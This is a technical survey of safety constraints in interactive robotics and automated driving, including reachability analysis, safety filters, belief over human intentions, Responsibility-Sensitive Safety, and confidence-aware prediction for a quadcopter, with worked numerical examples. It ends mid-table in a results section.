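# Safety constraints over human beliefs and intentions in interactive robotics and driving

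## Safe sets, beliefs and hidden intentions

Interactive robotics deals with machines that share space with people, such as cars in mixed traffic, delivery robots on pavements and robot arms on assembly lines. These machines have safety constraints, which are conditions they must never violate. Engineers have mostly written these constraints over physical quantities like positions, speeds and distances. But whether a car can safely drive past somebody at the kerb also depends on whether that person intends to cross, which no sensor measures. Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, argues that safety therefore depends on what the robot believes about other people as well as on where everybody is. A wrong or late belief can cause a crash even when the driving policy would be safe with perfect information.

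The mathematics behind most of this work comes from the theory of pursuit games, which Rufus Isaacs developed in the 1950s. Control engineers built on it to create Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method that computes, for every situation a machine could be in, whether it can still avoid harm no matter what the other party does. The tutorial *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the method with two aircraft that must stay five miles apart, where the goal is to find the positions that already make a violation unavoidable. Applying the same analysis to intentions is newer, and an example with one car and one pedestrian is enough to introduce the tools.

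### Failure set and safe set

In this example, a car 5 metres long drives down a straight road at 10 metres per second (36 km/h). A pedestrian stands ahead of it at the kerb, 3 metres to the side of its path. The car can hold its speed or brake at 5 metres per second squared, but cannot swerve. The pedestrian can stand still or walk straight across at 2 metres per second.

The *state* $x$ is the list of numbers that specifies the physical situation at one moment. Three numbers are enough here: the car's distance to the line the pedestrian would walk along, the car's speed, and how far the pedestrian has walked.

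The *failure set* contains the states that count as harm. A designer specifies it with a margin function $g(x)$, which is negative exactly on those states. For this example, let $g$ be the gap between car and pedestrian in metres, minus one, so that any gap under a metre is a failure. Everything computed afterwards depends on this choice, so a pass at 1.10 metres does not count as harm even if it terrifies the pedestrian.

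A car can be outside the failure set and still be unable to avoid entering it. When the car is 8 metres before the line, the gap is about 8.5 metres, so $g$ is about 7.5 and no failure has occurred. But if the pedestrian sets off now, the car needs 10 metres to stop, so braking leaves it standing across the pedestrian's path. If it holds its speed instead, its rear bumper clears the line after 1.3 seconds, by which time the pedestrian is 40 centimetres from the car's path. Both choices end in failure. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the fundamental problem of safety-critical control is that an action that violates no constraint now can still lead to a state from which nobody can prevent a failure.

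The *safe set* contains the states from which the robot has a strategy that keeps it out of the failure set, whatever the other agent does within the behaviours the analysis allows. With the pedestrian still at the kerb and the car at 10 metres per second, the car is safe at 11 metres or more because it can stop with a metre to spare. It is also safe at a little under 5 metres because it will have passed before the pedestrian can get near. Between those distances, it has no such strategy. Even in this toy problem, a simple rule such as "keep your distance" would miss part of the safe set.

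### The Isaacs equation

Reachability replaces the yes-or-no question "is this state safe?" with a number. The *safety value function* $V(x)$ is the smallest margin that will ever occur from $x$ onwards if the car defends itself as well as it can and the pedestrian does the worst thing possible. It is zero or more exactly on the safe set. When time moves in steps, $V$ satisfies the discrete-time Isaacs equation, which Hu states in this form (with $a$ for the robot's action and $h$ for the human's):

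$$V(x) = \min\Big\{\, g(x),\ \max_{a \in A}\ \min_{h \in H}\ V\big(f(x,a,h)\big) \Big\}$$

The function $f$ models the physics, taking the current state and both actions and returning the next state. The inner minimum selects the pedestrian action that is worst for the car from $H$, the *control bound*, which is the set of pedestrian actions the analysis allows. The outer maximum selects the car's best action given that reply. The minimum with $g(x)$ accounts for the present, since a good future does not undo a current failure.

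The order of the max and the min matters because, with the min inside, the pedestrian in effect sees the car's action before responding. Bansal and colleagues explain that this need not be how people really react. For any action the car chooses, one of the person's possible actions will be the worst, and a guarantee has to cover it.

Now put the car 12 metres before the line and let each step last one second. There are two actions on each side, so there are four possible next states, with these values of $V$ in metres:

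| | Pedestrian waits for this second | Pedestrian sets off |
|---|---|---|
| Car brakes | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Car holds speed | 0.6 | −1.0 |

Braking brings the car to rest 2 metres short of the line, which leaves a margin of 1 metre whatever the pedestrian does. Holding speed brings the car to within 2 metres of the line. If the pedestrian has waited, the car gets past with a gap of about 1.6 metres, even if the pedestrian then sets off. A pedestrian who set off at once can walk into its side. The worst entry in the braking row is 1.0 and the worst entry in the other row is −1.0, so the maximum is 1.0. The current margin is about 11.4, and $V(x)$ is the smaller number, 1.0. The state is safe, but only because braking is available. (These values count the gap during each second as well as at its end. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, warn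 that real systems need the same care between time steps.)

The values of the next states in the table were given, but they depend on the states after them. The standard way to compute them is to start with $V = g$ everywhere, apply the right-hand side of the equation to every state, and repeat until the values stop changing. After $n$ passes, $V$ accounts for failures up to $n$ steps ahead. In continuous time, the same reasoning gives a partial differential equation, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation, which gives the method its name.

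### A filter that switches

A *safety filter* uses $V$ to supervise some other controller. Wang and colleagues divide it into three parts: a monitor that judges the action the task controller proposes, a fallback policy that can always keep the robot safe, and a rule for intervening. The simplest rule is a switch:

$$a = \begin{cases} a_{\text{task}} & \text{if } \min_{h \in H} V\big(f(x,a_{\text{task}},h)\big) \ge 0 \\ a_{\text{safe}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

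Here $a_{\text{safe}}$ is the action that attains the maximum in the Isaacs equation. Suppose the car's route planner proposes to hold speed all the way. At 30 metres the filter allows this, because even if the pedestrian starts walking, the car will be 20 metres away a second later and can still stop. At 12 metres the worst entry for holding speed is −1.0, so the filter brakes.

The guarantee follows by induction. If $V(x)$ is zero or more, then the max-min term is too, so the fallback leads to a next state with $V$ of zero or more whatever the pedestrian does. An action that passes the monitor does the same by definition. A car that starts in the safe set therefore never leaves it. Wang and colleagues point out that when the task controller keeps pushing the car toward the boundary, control can switch back and forth and make the motion jerky. Other filters adjust the proposed action gradually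 instead.

The safe set that $V$ describes is also the largest possible one, so no filter can intervene later and still give the same guarantee. If the robot is too cautious, the assumption to re-examine is $H$, the set of actions the analysis allows the person to take, rather than the calculation.

### Why worst-case robots freeze

The car in the example brakes at 12 metres for everyone at the kerb, including people waiting for a bus, so it would hardly move on a busy street. A *worst-case filter* guards against every physically possible action and learns nothing during the encounter, so it cannot rule out that the person will step into the road. If the analysis could rule this out, the car would pass 3 metres to the side of the person and the filter would not intervene.

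*Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured how much caution slows a car in a simulated road crossing, where the car did not know whether the person was a pedestrian or a faster Segway rider. A policy that planned for the worst case took 6.27 seconds on average to complete its drive, about 40% longer than the 4.49 seconds taken by a policy that assumed the likelier type. Over 1,000 trials, the worst-case policy never failed, while the faster one failed in 11%.

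In crowds, caution about what people might do can keep a robot from making any progress. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) describes this as the freezing (or frozen) robot problem. The robot predicts where each person might go and draws a region of uncertainty around each prediction. Past a certain level of complexity, these regions cover every way forward. The planner then judges all paths unsafe, and the robot stops or makes pointless evasive moves, even though a usable path typically exists. The planners in that work predict and plan without solving a game, but the cause is closely related, since so many human actions are possible that no robot action is safe against all of them.

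Trautman argues that better prediction does not prevent freezing. Even with exact predictions of each person's path, a robot would still find its way blocked by a group walking toward it shoulder to shoulder. It would go around them, although they would have made room, because it lacks a model of cooperation. Trautman tested this claim in 488 runs in a university dining hall at peak hours and found that a planner without such a model behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best cooperative planner, which did about as well as human operators driving the robot remotely.

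Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2024), in *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch*, extend the diagnosis to nearly empty spaces, as when an automated car creeps across an intersection. They attribute the problem to misjudging how willing people are to share space, and in particular to assuming that this willingness stays constant during the encounter. For example, at a doorway wide enough for two, a robot that first predicts a pedestrian's path and then plans around it will dodge because the predicted path leaves it no room, whereas a real person would probably have shifted over a little.

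So at least two hidden facts about a person matter: where they intend to go and how they will respond to the robot. A more precise estimate of their destination does not help a robot that assumes nobody will ever yield.

### A belief over hidden states

A *hidden state*, written $\theta$, is a fact about the other agent that the robot cannot observe. It might be a goal, a willingness to yield or a type of road user. The robot's *belief* $b(\theta)$ is the probability it assigns to each possibility, and Bayes' rule updates the belief after each observed action:

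$$b_{t+1}(\theta) \propto P(h_t \mid x_t;\theta)\, b_t(\theta)$$

Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's old probability by how likely the observed action was under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to sum to one.

For the pedestrian at the kerb, the car might consider two hypotheses, *crossing* and *waiting for a bus*, with starting probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. In its model of people, someone who means to cross has a 0.7 chance of moving toward the road in any given second, and someone waiting for a bus has a 0.1 chance. If the pedestrian moves toward the road, the car multiplies each starting probability by the chance of that move, which gives 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for crossing and 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 for waiting. These sum to 0.28, so the new probability of crossing is 0.21 / 0.28 = 0.75. A second such move would raise it to about 0.95.

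If the pedestrian had stood still instead, the products would have been 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, and the probability of crossing would have dropped to 0.125.

The belief can then shrink the control bound. A designer picks a threshold, say 0.2, and the filter guards only against actions that fit some hypothesis with at least that probability. The crossing hypothesis has a probability of 0.125, so the filter ignores it and the car at 12 metres may hold its speed. The gain is larger when the hypotheses differ more. In the road crossing that Hu and colleagues simulate, a pedestrian crosses at up to 2 metres per second and a Segway rider at up to 8, so a filter that never learns must allow for 8 metres per second even when the person is walking.

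Suppose the pedestrian who has just stood still now sets off. One update raises the probability of crossing from 0.125 back to 0.5, and the filter immediately restores the full control bound. But this comes too late, because a second has passed and the car is now 2 metres from the line, in the bottom-right cell of the table, with a value of −1.0. Any filter that guards against fewer actions because of a belief relies on people not to take the actions it has excluded. How far a designer can justify that reliance is a recurring dispute in this field.

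A less crude approach makes the belief part of the state, so that $V$ depends on both $x$ and $b$. Hu and colleagues point out that earlier safety methods held the belief fixed throughout the analysis, as if the robot would learn nothing more. Here the game includes the belief updates. People who are about to cross usually turn or edge forward first, and $V$ can account for whether the car will detect this while it still has room to stop. It can also account for a person who behaves ambiguously for as long as possible.

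### What a coordinate costs

The exact method stores $V$ at every point of a grid, so each belief coordinate added to the state multiplies the number of values it must store. With 50 points per axis, the toy example's three coordinates make 125,000 grid points, and adding one belief coordinate raises that to about 6 million. A laptop can handle either grid.

Realistic models fill up faster. At 50 points per axis, 5 dimensions need about 3 × 10^8 points, 7 need about 8 × 10^11, and 18 need about 4 × 10^30. At four bytes per value the first fits in 1.3 gigabytes and the second takes about 3 terabytes; no computer could store the third. Eighteen is a real case. The full version of the road crossing in Hu has five numbers for the car, two for the person, two for the belief about what kind of road user the person is, and nine for the belief about where the person is heading. More than half of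 the state describes what the car thinks. (Probabilities sum to one, so 16 numbers would do, but that still means about 10^27 points.)

The grid takes computing time as well as memory, because the solver must visit every point in every pass. Wang and colleagues note that in the continuous-time method, a finer grid also requires smaller time steps and therefore more passes. Using different numbers of points along different axes helps somewhat. Their five-dimensional race car example uses 122 points along one axis and only 13 along another, for about 1.6 × 10^8 points in total.

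Estimates of how many dimensions exact computation can handle have changed little. Chen and Tomlin (2015), in *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems*, wrote that problems become intractable at about five dimensions. Bui, Giovanis and colleagues (2022), in *OptimizedDP*, reached six and called that the practical limit for a personal computer with 32 gigabytes of memory, which can hold a single six-dimensional grid of about 45 points per axis. Wang and colleagues also put the limit at six on standard hardware. Faster hardware reduces computation time, but that time still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, write that even with their much faster solver, "we only move the constants". For problems with more dimensions, researchers can split the problem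 into smaller ones when its structure allows, or train a neural network to approximate $V$ and give up the automatic guarantee.

An exact safe set can therefore have only about five or six coordinates, and describing the physical state of one car and one pedestrian can take all of them. The nine cases below test whether a few coordinates can capture a harm that depends on what people want, expect or are willing to do, and how fast the computation can scale when a few are not enough.

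## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: fixed assumptions about other drivers

The simplest way to shrink the control bound is to fix it in advance, by deciding which actions a careful driver must expect from other people and ignoring the rest. Researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, proposed such rules in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) and called them Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The rules are based on the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their acts could harm others. The researchers argue that driving would be impossible if drivers had to allow for the extreme worst case, so people make reasonable assumptions about how badly others will behave. RSS turns those assumptions into numerical limits. If someone exceeds a limit and a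 crash follows, that person is responsible under RSS.

A car that follows RSS uses only positions, speeds, the road layout and a list of constants, and does not estimate anyone's goals. It applies five rules to these inputs: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, take care where the view is limited, and avoid a crash whenever that is possible without causing another.

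### The following distance

The rule against hitting someone from behind sets a minimum gap between two cars in the same lane:

$$d_{\min} = \max\{0,\ D_r - D_f\}, \qquad D_r = \rho v_r + \frac{a_r \rho^2}{2} + \frac{(v_r + a_r \rho)^2}{2 b_r}, \qquad D_f = \frac{v_f^2}{2 b_f}$$

- $D_r$ and $D_f$ are the distances that the rear car and the front car cover before they stop. If $D_f$ is the larger, the required gap is zero.
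- $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the two cars' speeds.
- $\rho$ is the rear car's response time.
- $a_r$ is the most the rear car might accelerate before it responds.
- $b_r$ is the least braking the rear car will then apply.
- $b_f$ is the hardest braking it expects from the front car.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car responds after 1 second, might accelerate at 2 m/s² until then, and brakes at 4 m/s² or more. It assumes that the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car covers 21 metres and reaches 22 m/s before it responds, then needs another 60.5 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres. The gap must therefore be at least 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres, or 2.8 seconds of driving at 20 m/s.

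If the front car is assumed to brake at no more than 6 m/s², its calculated stopping distance grows to 33.3 metres and the required gap falls to about 48 metres. Only the assumption about the other driver has changed. If that driver brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car, following at the shorter gap, behaves as badly as its own limits permit, it hits the stationary front car at about 8 metres per second (29 km/h).

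In the terms of the previous section, the state has three coordinates (the gap and two speeds), and the actual gap minus $d_{\min}$ serves as the safety value function. Computing it takes one line of arithmetic instead of a grid. When the gap falls below $d_{\min}$, the rear car must start braking at $b_r$ or harder within $\rho$ seconds and continue until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. RSS calls this the *proper response*. It works as a safety filter on top of any driving policy, including a human one.

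Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018), in *Vision Zero*, contrast this with automatic emergency braking, which reacts to the time left before a collision at current speeds. A system that brakes two seconds before impact would let a car travelling at 10 metres per second follow 3 centimetres behind one travelling at 9.99, because it doesn't account for the possibility that the front car brakes.

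### Cut-ins, right of way and hidden pedestrians

For cut-ins, RSS adds a safe sideways distance. Two cars are far enough apart sideways if they could accelerate toward each other at a set maximum rate for the response time, then brake sideways, and still end with a small margin between them. A situation is dangerous only when the lengthwise and sideways distances are both too small, and whichever became too small last determines who must act. When a driver starts to cut in just ahead of another car, the lengthwise distance is already too small, so the driver must stop moving sideways. With the numbers above, a driver 56.5 metres ahead may change lanes, and the car behind must then keep its distance.

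Some drivers will move over anyway. The other car must then brake or swerve if it can avoid the crash without breaking the safety limits that protect everyone else. To find such a manoeuvre, it predicts only that the offending driver will keep the same acceleration.

At a junction, a car with priority may drive normally as long as the other car can still stop before entering. But priority does not excuse a crash, so a car approaching on a green light must brake for a car stuck in the junction against a red light if it has the distance to do so. When the other car's route is a hidden state, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues require a response to every possible route, so on this point RSS behaves like a worst-case filter.

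Priority between cars and pedestrians depends on the type of road and any traffic lights. On a residential street, the pedestrian has priority. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that a pedestrian standing there, with a response time of half a second and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², needs 50 centimetres to start moving and stop again, so a car must be able to brake without coming within 50 centimetres of them. But if a pedestrian is standing on the pavement at a crossing and their light is red, the car may assume that they will stay there. If they step out anyway, the car must stop if it can, but RSS does not hold it responsible for hitting them if they stepped out too late for it to stop.

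Under that assumption, the car in the previous section, which braked at 12 metres for everyone at the kerb, could keep its speed on a road where cars have priority. A pedestrian who stepped out too late would be hurt just as badly, but the filter would no longer have to prevent that crash.

RSS also makes fixed assumptions about hidden road users. A car that allowed for traffic at any speed behind every building could never pull out of a side road, so RSS caps the speed the car must allow for. The car must still approach slowly enough to respond safely to anyone moving within that cap. For a child behind a parked car, the cap applies to sideways speed, and the driver may assume that nobody will dash out.

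### Why pairs are enough

The car checks every other road user separately, so doubling the number of road users doubles the number of checks. Each check limits the car's acceleration or steering, and the car stays within the strictest limits. If the car analyzed all road users jointly, the number of states would grow exponentially, as it does for the grids in the previous section. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe each nearby car with six numbers (position, speed and acceleration, lengthwise and sideways), so even with ten values for each number, $k$ cars have $10^{6k}$ possible states.

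Checking each pair of cars separately works only if the resulting duties never conflict. RSS avoids conflicts by defining each duty relative to the car's own lane, so a duty is either to brake along the lane or to stop drifting across it. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, a car with another braking in front of it would have to accelerate and brake at once. Resolving that conflict would require considering all three cars together.

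### What the guarantee leaves out

No driver can rule out being in a crash, because a car surrounded by traffic cannot stop a neighbour from steering into it. RSS therefore promises only that a car making its proper responses will not cause a crash. The 2017 paper also proves that there would be no collisions if every road user complied, a result it calls "utopia". *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) provides a machine-checked proof for the car-following rule.

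These proofs assume that the car perceives its surroundings correctly and that its brakes work. They also allow for crashes in which neither vehicle involved is at fault. If the car ahead swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle, the car behind may hit that vehicle even though it kept a safe distance from the car ahead. Under the rules, the driver who swerved responded badly but was not involved in the collision.

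The distance formula also has a flaw, which Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) describe in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*. They found it while checking RSS in a project with Intel, then Mobileye's owner. The original proof assumes that the front car brakes harder than the rear one. If this is reversed in the example above, with the rear car braking at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4 m/s², the formula gives a minimum gap of only 1.25 metres. The rear car's calculated stopping point is behind the front car's, but after 2.5 seconds the rear car would have gained 7.5 metres on the front car and so would have hit it. The paper adds a second formula for this case.

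### IEEE 2846 and "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour

In 2022, the engineering body IEEE turned the idea of reasonable assumptions into a standard, IEEE 2846. According to IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), the standard sets out the minimum assumptions that developers must consider about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users when building a safety model. It does not prescribe RSS or any other model. Mobileye's competitors also took part in the project. In mid-2022, IEEE reported that Francesca Favaro of Waymo had taken over as acting chair from Intel's Jack Weast, who co-wrote the critique above.

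The assumptions are mostly physical. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) applied the standard's method to driving scenarios and expressed the results as kinematic bounds, such as limits on speed and acceleration. The standard does not cover errors in prediction and perception, and IEEE states that compliance does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. In 2025, IEEE approved an amendment from a project to add scenarios and types of road user.

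### What driverless services disclose

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the values of RSS's parameters. Two rules for automated driving, UN Regulation 157 and EU Regulation 2022/1426, use human driving performance as their baseline for acceptable risk, according to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025). Companies also disclose more about how their systems compare with human drivers than about the limits they assume on other people's behaviour.

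Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a learned model that predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car. A separate onboard layer then verifies those trajectories. The description omits how hard Waymo assumes another car might brake, how suddenly it assumes a pedestrian might step out, and what would make the layer reject a trajectory.

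Waymo says more about intentions when it describes how it tests its cars. In June 2026, it introduced ReD, a simulated careful driver that updates its beliefs as a situation develops and allows for uncertainty about what others intend. Waymo uses ReD as a benchmark for its cars' collision avoidance and does not describe it as part of the software that drives them.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, published an account of its safety case in August 2026. The Next Web (2026) reports that a separate collision checker with its own perception can veto the main system's planned trajectory. For rare emergencies, Zoox requires the robotaxi to do at least as well as nominal human drivers in simulation, according to CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026). How cautious such a checker is depends on its assumptions about what other people will do next.

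In April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi hit a passenger car in Las Vegas. Zoox issued a recall and updated 270 vehicles to correct what it called an "inaccurately confident prediction", according to The Verge Today's *Amazon zoox recall robotaxi las vegas crash software fix*. The risk arose at over 40 mph, when another car approached the robotaxi's lane from a driveway and then stopped. At least in that situation, the robotaxi's safety depended on correctly predicting what another driver would do.

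Mobileye still presents RSS on its website, so its approach to other drivers is public. The company has been slower to put vehicles on the road without safety drivers. In its 2025 results, it expected to start removing them in 2026. Popa (2026), in *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027*, reports that the company also plans to run its own robotaxi service.

### One bound for every driver

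The main criticism of RSS is that its fixed assumptions will be too cautious for some drivers and too lax for others. In the example above, a car that assumes braking of 8 m/s² keeps 56.5 metres behind every vehicle. Behind a lorry that can manage only 5 m/s², 41.5 metres would be enough. Behind a sports car that can brake at 10 m/s², it needs 61.5 metres.

Road conditions make the range of required gaps far wider. For two cars travelling at 25 metres per second, Koopman and colleagues calculated gaps from 1.4 metres to 727 metres, depending on the assumptions about their braking. The longest was for a car on ice following one with excellent grip.

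Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues anticipated this objection in 2017. They accept that a front car can brake harder than the assumed limit and that the proof then fails. But without a limit, a driver would have to treat every car ahead as stationary, which in the example means a gap of 81.5 metres. They conclude that regulators should choose reasonable values, which can differ between robots and humans and between dry, wet and icy roads. In 2018 they added that crowd-sourced maps could show how people behave on each road and help regulators set rules for it.

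This reply covers differences in location and weather, but two drivers on the same road on the same day still get the same bound.

Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into many small regions, each with its own limits and proof, and using probabilities to choose between them. Their example is a street lined with parked cars. If drivers assumed that every parked car hid a child about to run out, traffic would never move. But a ball rolling into the road makes it much more likely that a child will run out, and the car should then switch to a region with a very low speed. The proof for each region still holds, but it protects the car only if the car has chosen the right region.

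Others have tried to adjust the assumptions to the people nearby. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, lists awareness of intentions as a direction for future work, since a car's turn signal changes what other drivers ought to do. *SafeCast* (2025) infers limits on acceleration and braking from the past movements of surrounding traffic, partly to reduce excessive caution. *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* (2026) learns from human driving data how people share responsibility for avoiding each other, and outputs a range of possible splits instead of a fixed one. A companion guide from IEEE, IEEE 3321-2024, also covers updating the assumptions as a scenario unfolds. A bound that adapts to the observed driver, like the one in the roundabout case below, can be tighter than any fixed bound a regulator would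 be willing to set, but a wrong inference can then put the car in danger even if the other driver behaves reasonably.

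## A quadcopter and a walking person: confidence in the prediction

A robot that predicts what people will do needs to detect when its predictions are wrong. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a small quadcopter that crosses a room where someone is walking. The quadcopter predicts the person's path from a list of places they might be heading. It also continually estimates how well its model explains the person's movements, and leaves them more space when the model explains them poorly.

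The room is 3.66 metres square. The quadcopter's planned speed is up to 0.25 metres per second in each direction, while the person walks at about 1 metre per second. The failure set covers a 30-centimetre square around the person at every altitude, so flying over them also counts as a failure. A worst-case filter would soon leave the quadcopter nowhere safe to fly, because a person standing in the middle can reach any corner in 2.6 seconds.

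### The noisily rational model

The predictions come from the noisily rational model, which has its roots in econometrics and cognitive science. It assumes that people usually choose actions that serve their goal, and choose worse actions less often:

$$P(h \mid x;\beta,\theta) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(x,h;\theta)}}{\sum_{h'} e^{\beta Q(x,h';\theta)}}$$

Here $x$ is the person's position, $h$ is their next step and $\theta$ is their goal. $Q$ measures how good the step is. In the quadcopter example, it is minus the length in metres of a route that starts with that step and then runs straight to the goal. If the goal is 5 metres ahead, a one-metre step toward it has a $Q$ of −5. A one-metre step to the side leaves 5.1 metres to walk, so its $Q$ is −6.1.

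The number $\beta$ sets how much these differences matter. When $\beta$ is zero, the person is equally likely to take any step. As $\beta$ grows, the probability of the best step approaches one.

Researchers traditionally call $\beta$ the rationality coefficient and read a low value as a sign that the person is acting at random. Fisac and colleagues keep the formula but call $\beta$ *model confidence*, meaning how reliable the robot's model of the person currently is. Somebody who walks around spilled coffee is behaving sensibly, and looks irrational only if the quadcopter's model leaves out the spill. Bajcsy (2022), in *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, adds that the old name makes it seem that the person is at fault, when the failure is mostly the model's.

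Under this interpretation, $\beta$ is a hidden state that can change during an encounter, so the robot keeps a belief about it. If the robot tracks only goals, Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed goals, even when the person is going somewhere else. For the pedestrian at the kerb, the car considered only crossing and waiting for a bus, so it would have interpreted looking for dropped keys as one or the other. A robot that also tracks $\beta$ can infer that none of its explanations fits well.

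### What one detour does to the belief

Suppose the robot considers two values of $\beta$, 10 for high confidence and 0.05 for low, and gives each a probability of 0.5. The person can either step directly toward the goal or take a detour that costs one unit of $Q$. The model gives these probabilities:

| | High confidence (β = 10) | Low confidence (β = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct step | 0.999955 | 0.5125 |
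| Detour | 0.000045 | 0.4875 |

If the person steps directly toward the goal, the probability of high confidence rises from 0.5 to 0.999955 / (0.999955 + 0.5125), or about 0.66. If they take the detour, the probability falls to 0.000045 / (0.000045 + 0.4875), which is less than 0.0001.

The low-confidence model gives a direct step about an even chance, so seeing one is only weak evidence for high confidence. The high-confidence model all but rules out the detour, so a single detour nearly refutes it. This asymmetry helps safety because a robot that loses confidence without good reason wastes a few seconds, while one that stays confident for too long may fly into somebody. Small wobbles change the belief only slightly. For example, a detour that adds just 5 centimetres lowers the probability of high confidence from 0.5 to 0.43.

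The asymmetry would weaken over time if the robot gave old and new observations equal weight. Each direct step nearly doubles the odds in favour of high confidence, so after 20 consecutive direct steps, the probability of high confidence would still be 98% following one detour. Fisac and colleagues therefore move the belief slightly back toward even odds between observations, which reduces the weight of older evidence.

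In Bajcsy's version, there is a fixed chance at each step that $\beta$ has been redrawn from its starting distribution. If that chance is 10%, the probability of high confidence can't exceed 95% before each observation, and one detour always cuts it below 0.2%. Fading also helps the robot regain trust. Four direct steps after the detour bring the probability back above a half, compared with 14 if the robot had started at even odds without fading.

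The 2018 system tracks about ten values of $\beta$ instead of two, and Bajcsy's uses five. Either system can also track the person's goal along with $\beta$.

### From prediction to flight plan

To plan a flight, the quadcopter first predicts where the person will be at each future moment. For each value of $\beta$, it starts from the person's current position, spreads the probability over the positions they could reach next, and repeats. It then averages these predictions, weighting each by the current probability of that $\beta$. Suppose the high-confidence prediction gives a 0.1% chance that the person will be in the way, and the low-confidence prediction gives 3%. If the robot assigns 90% probability to high confidence, the average is 0.39%. Just after the person takes a detour, the robot assigns most of the probability to low confidence, so the average is close to 3%.

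The quadcopter must also allow for its own flying errors. Its planner treats it as a point that can change velocity instantly, but a real quadcopter has to tilt before it can speed up sideways, and air currents push it off course. A method called FaSTrack uses Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to bound the resulting error before the flight. It solves a game in which the planned point moves to widen the gap between it and the quadcopter, with the worst wind the analysis allows, and the quadcopter moves to close it. The solution gives a box around the planned point and a controller that keeps the quadcopter inside it. The flight model has six coordinates, but the three directions of motion don't affect one another, so the game splits into three smaller ones.

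The planner then checks every point on a candidate path. It widens the 30-centimetre square by the dimensions of the box and adds up the probability that the person will be inside the resulting rectangle at that moment. If the total exceeds 1%, it rejects the point. In the example above, it accepts the point when the total is 0.39% and rejects it after the detour. The quadcopter follows the best path that remains and keeps replanning as new observations arrive.

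The worst-case analysis covers only the quadcopter's own flight. The quadcopter predicts the person's movement with probabilities, and the 1% threshold determines how much of their possible behaviour it ignores. Bajcsy shows that with a threshold of zero, the quadcopter would have to avoid everywhere the person could physically reach, as it would under a worst-case prediction.

With any higher threshold, very low confidence can make the robot less careful, because it spreads the probability thinly. If the person were equally likely to be anywhere within 3 metres after three seconds, the chance of their being in any given half-metre square would be 0.9%. The planner would then accept every such square, even though the person could be in any of them. Bajcsy notes that the share of the reachable area that the planner avoids shrinks as the prediction extends further ahead, and suggests using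 this to choose the threshold and the replanning rate.

### The riskiest moment stands in for the whole flight

The planner applies its 1% limit to single moments, but a flight consists of many. The probability of a collision at any point along the path is

$$P_{\text{coll}} = 1 - \prod_{\tau} P(\text{no collision at } \tau \mid \text{no collision before } \tau)$$

To calculate this exactly, the robot would have to consider every path the person might take, which is too slow during flight. Fisac and colleagues use the largest single-moment probability instead:

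$$P_{\text{coll}} \approx \max_{\tau} P(\text{collision at } \tau)$$

The planner's estimate, which is the risk at the riskiest moment, is a lower bound on the risk of the whole flight, since a collision at that moment is also a collision during the flight. Suppose a plan has 20 moments with a 1% risk each. If all the risk comes from one possible future, in which the person turns into the quadcopter's path and stays there, the total is 1%. If each moment's risk comes from a different future, the total is 20%, but the planner's estimate is still 1%.

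Treating the moments as independent would give 18%. Fisac and colleagues reject this assumption as unrealistic and too cautious, because people move continuously and someone who isn't in the way now probably won't be a moment later. Bajcsy adds that the independent estimate would approach 100% as the time steps got shorter, even if nothing about the flight changed.

Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation is optimistic. They defend it by pointing out that the robot never has to commit to a plan. As the person comes closer, the robot updates its predictions, detects the growing risk and changes course before a collision.

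This defence works only if a safe course still exists by then. The quadcopter is much slower than the person, so it could already be unable to avoid a collision, like the car 8 metres from the pedestrian. The planner doesn't compute in advance whether it will detect a change of mind in time to escape. That would require including a belief in the safety computation, as in the next case. Bajcsy concedes that even a strong guarantee for one plan would not ensure that later plans are safe.

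The claims for the method have become more modest. The 2018 paper said the trajectories would be "collision-free with arbitrarily high probability". The journal version, *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance* (Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), says they are collision-free with a high, user-specified probability "to a good approximation".

### Forty-eight recorded walks

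To test the method, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people with a motion-capture system. They replayed each walk while a simulated quadcopter flew to its goal, and measured how close it came to the person and how long it took. They compared three versions of the quadcopter, one that inferred $\beta$ and two that kept it fixed at 0.05 or 10. There were 16 walks in each of three settings:

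| Setting | Closest distance to the person | Flight time |
|---|---|---|
| Complete model: the person walks straight to a known goal | Similar for all three | Similar for all three |
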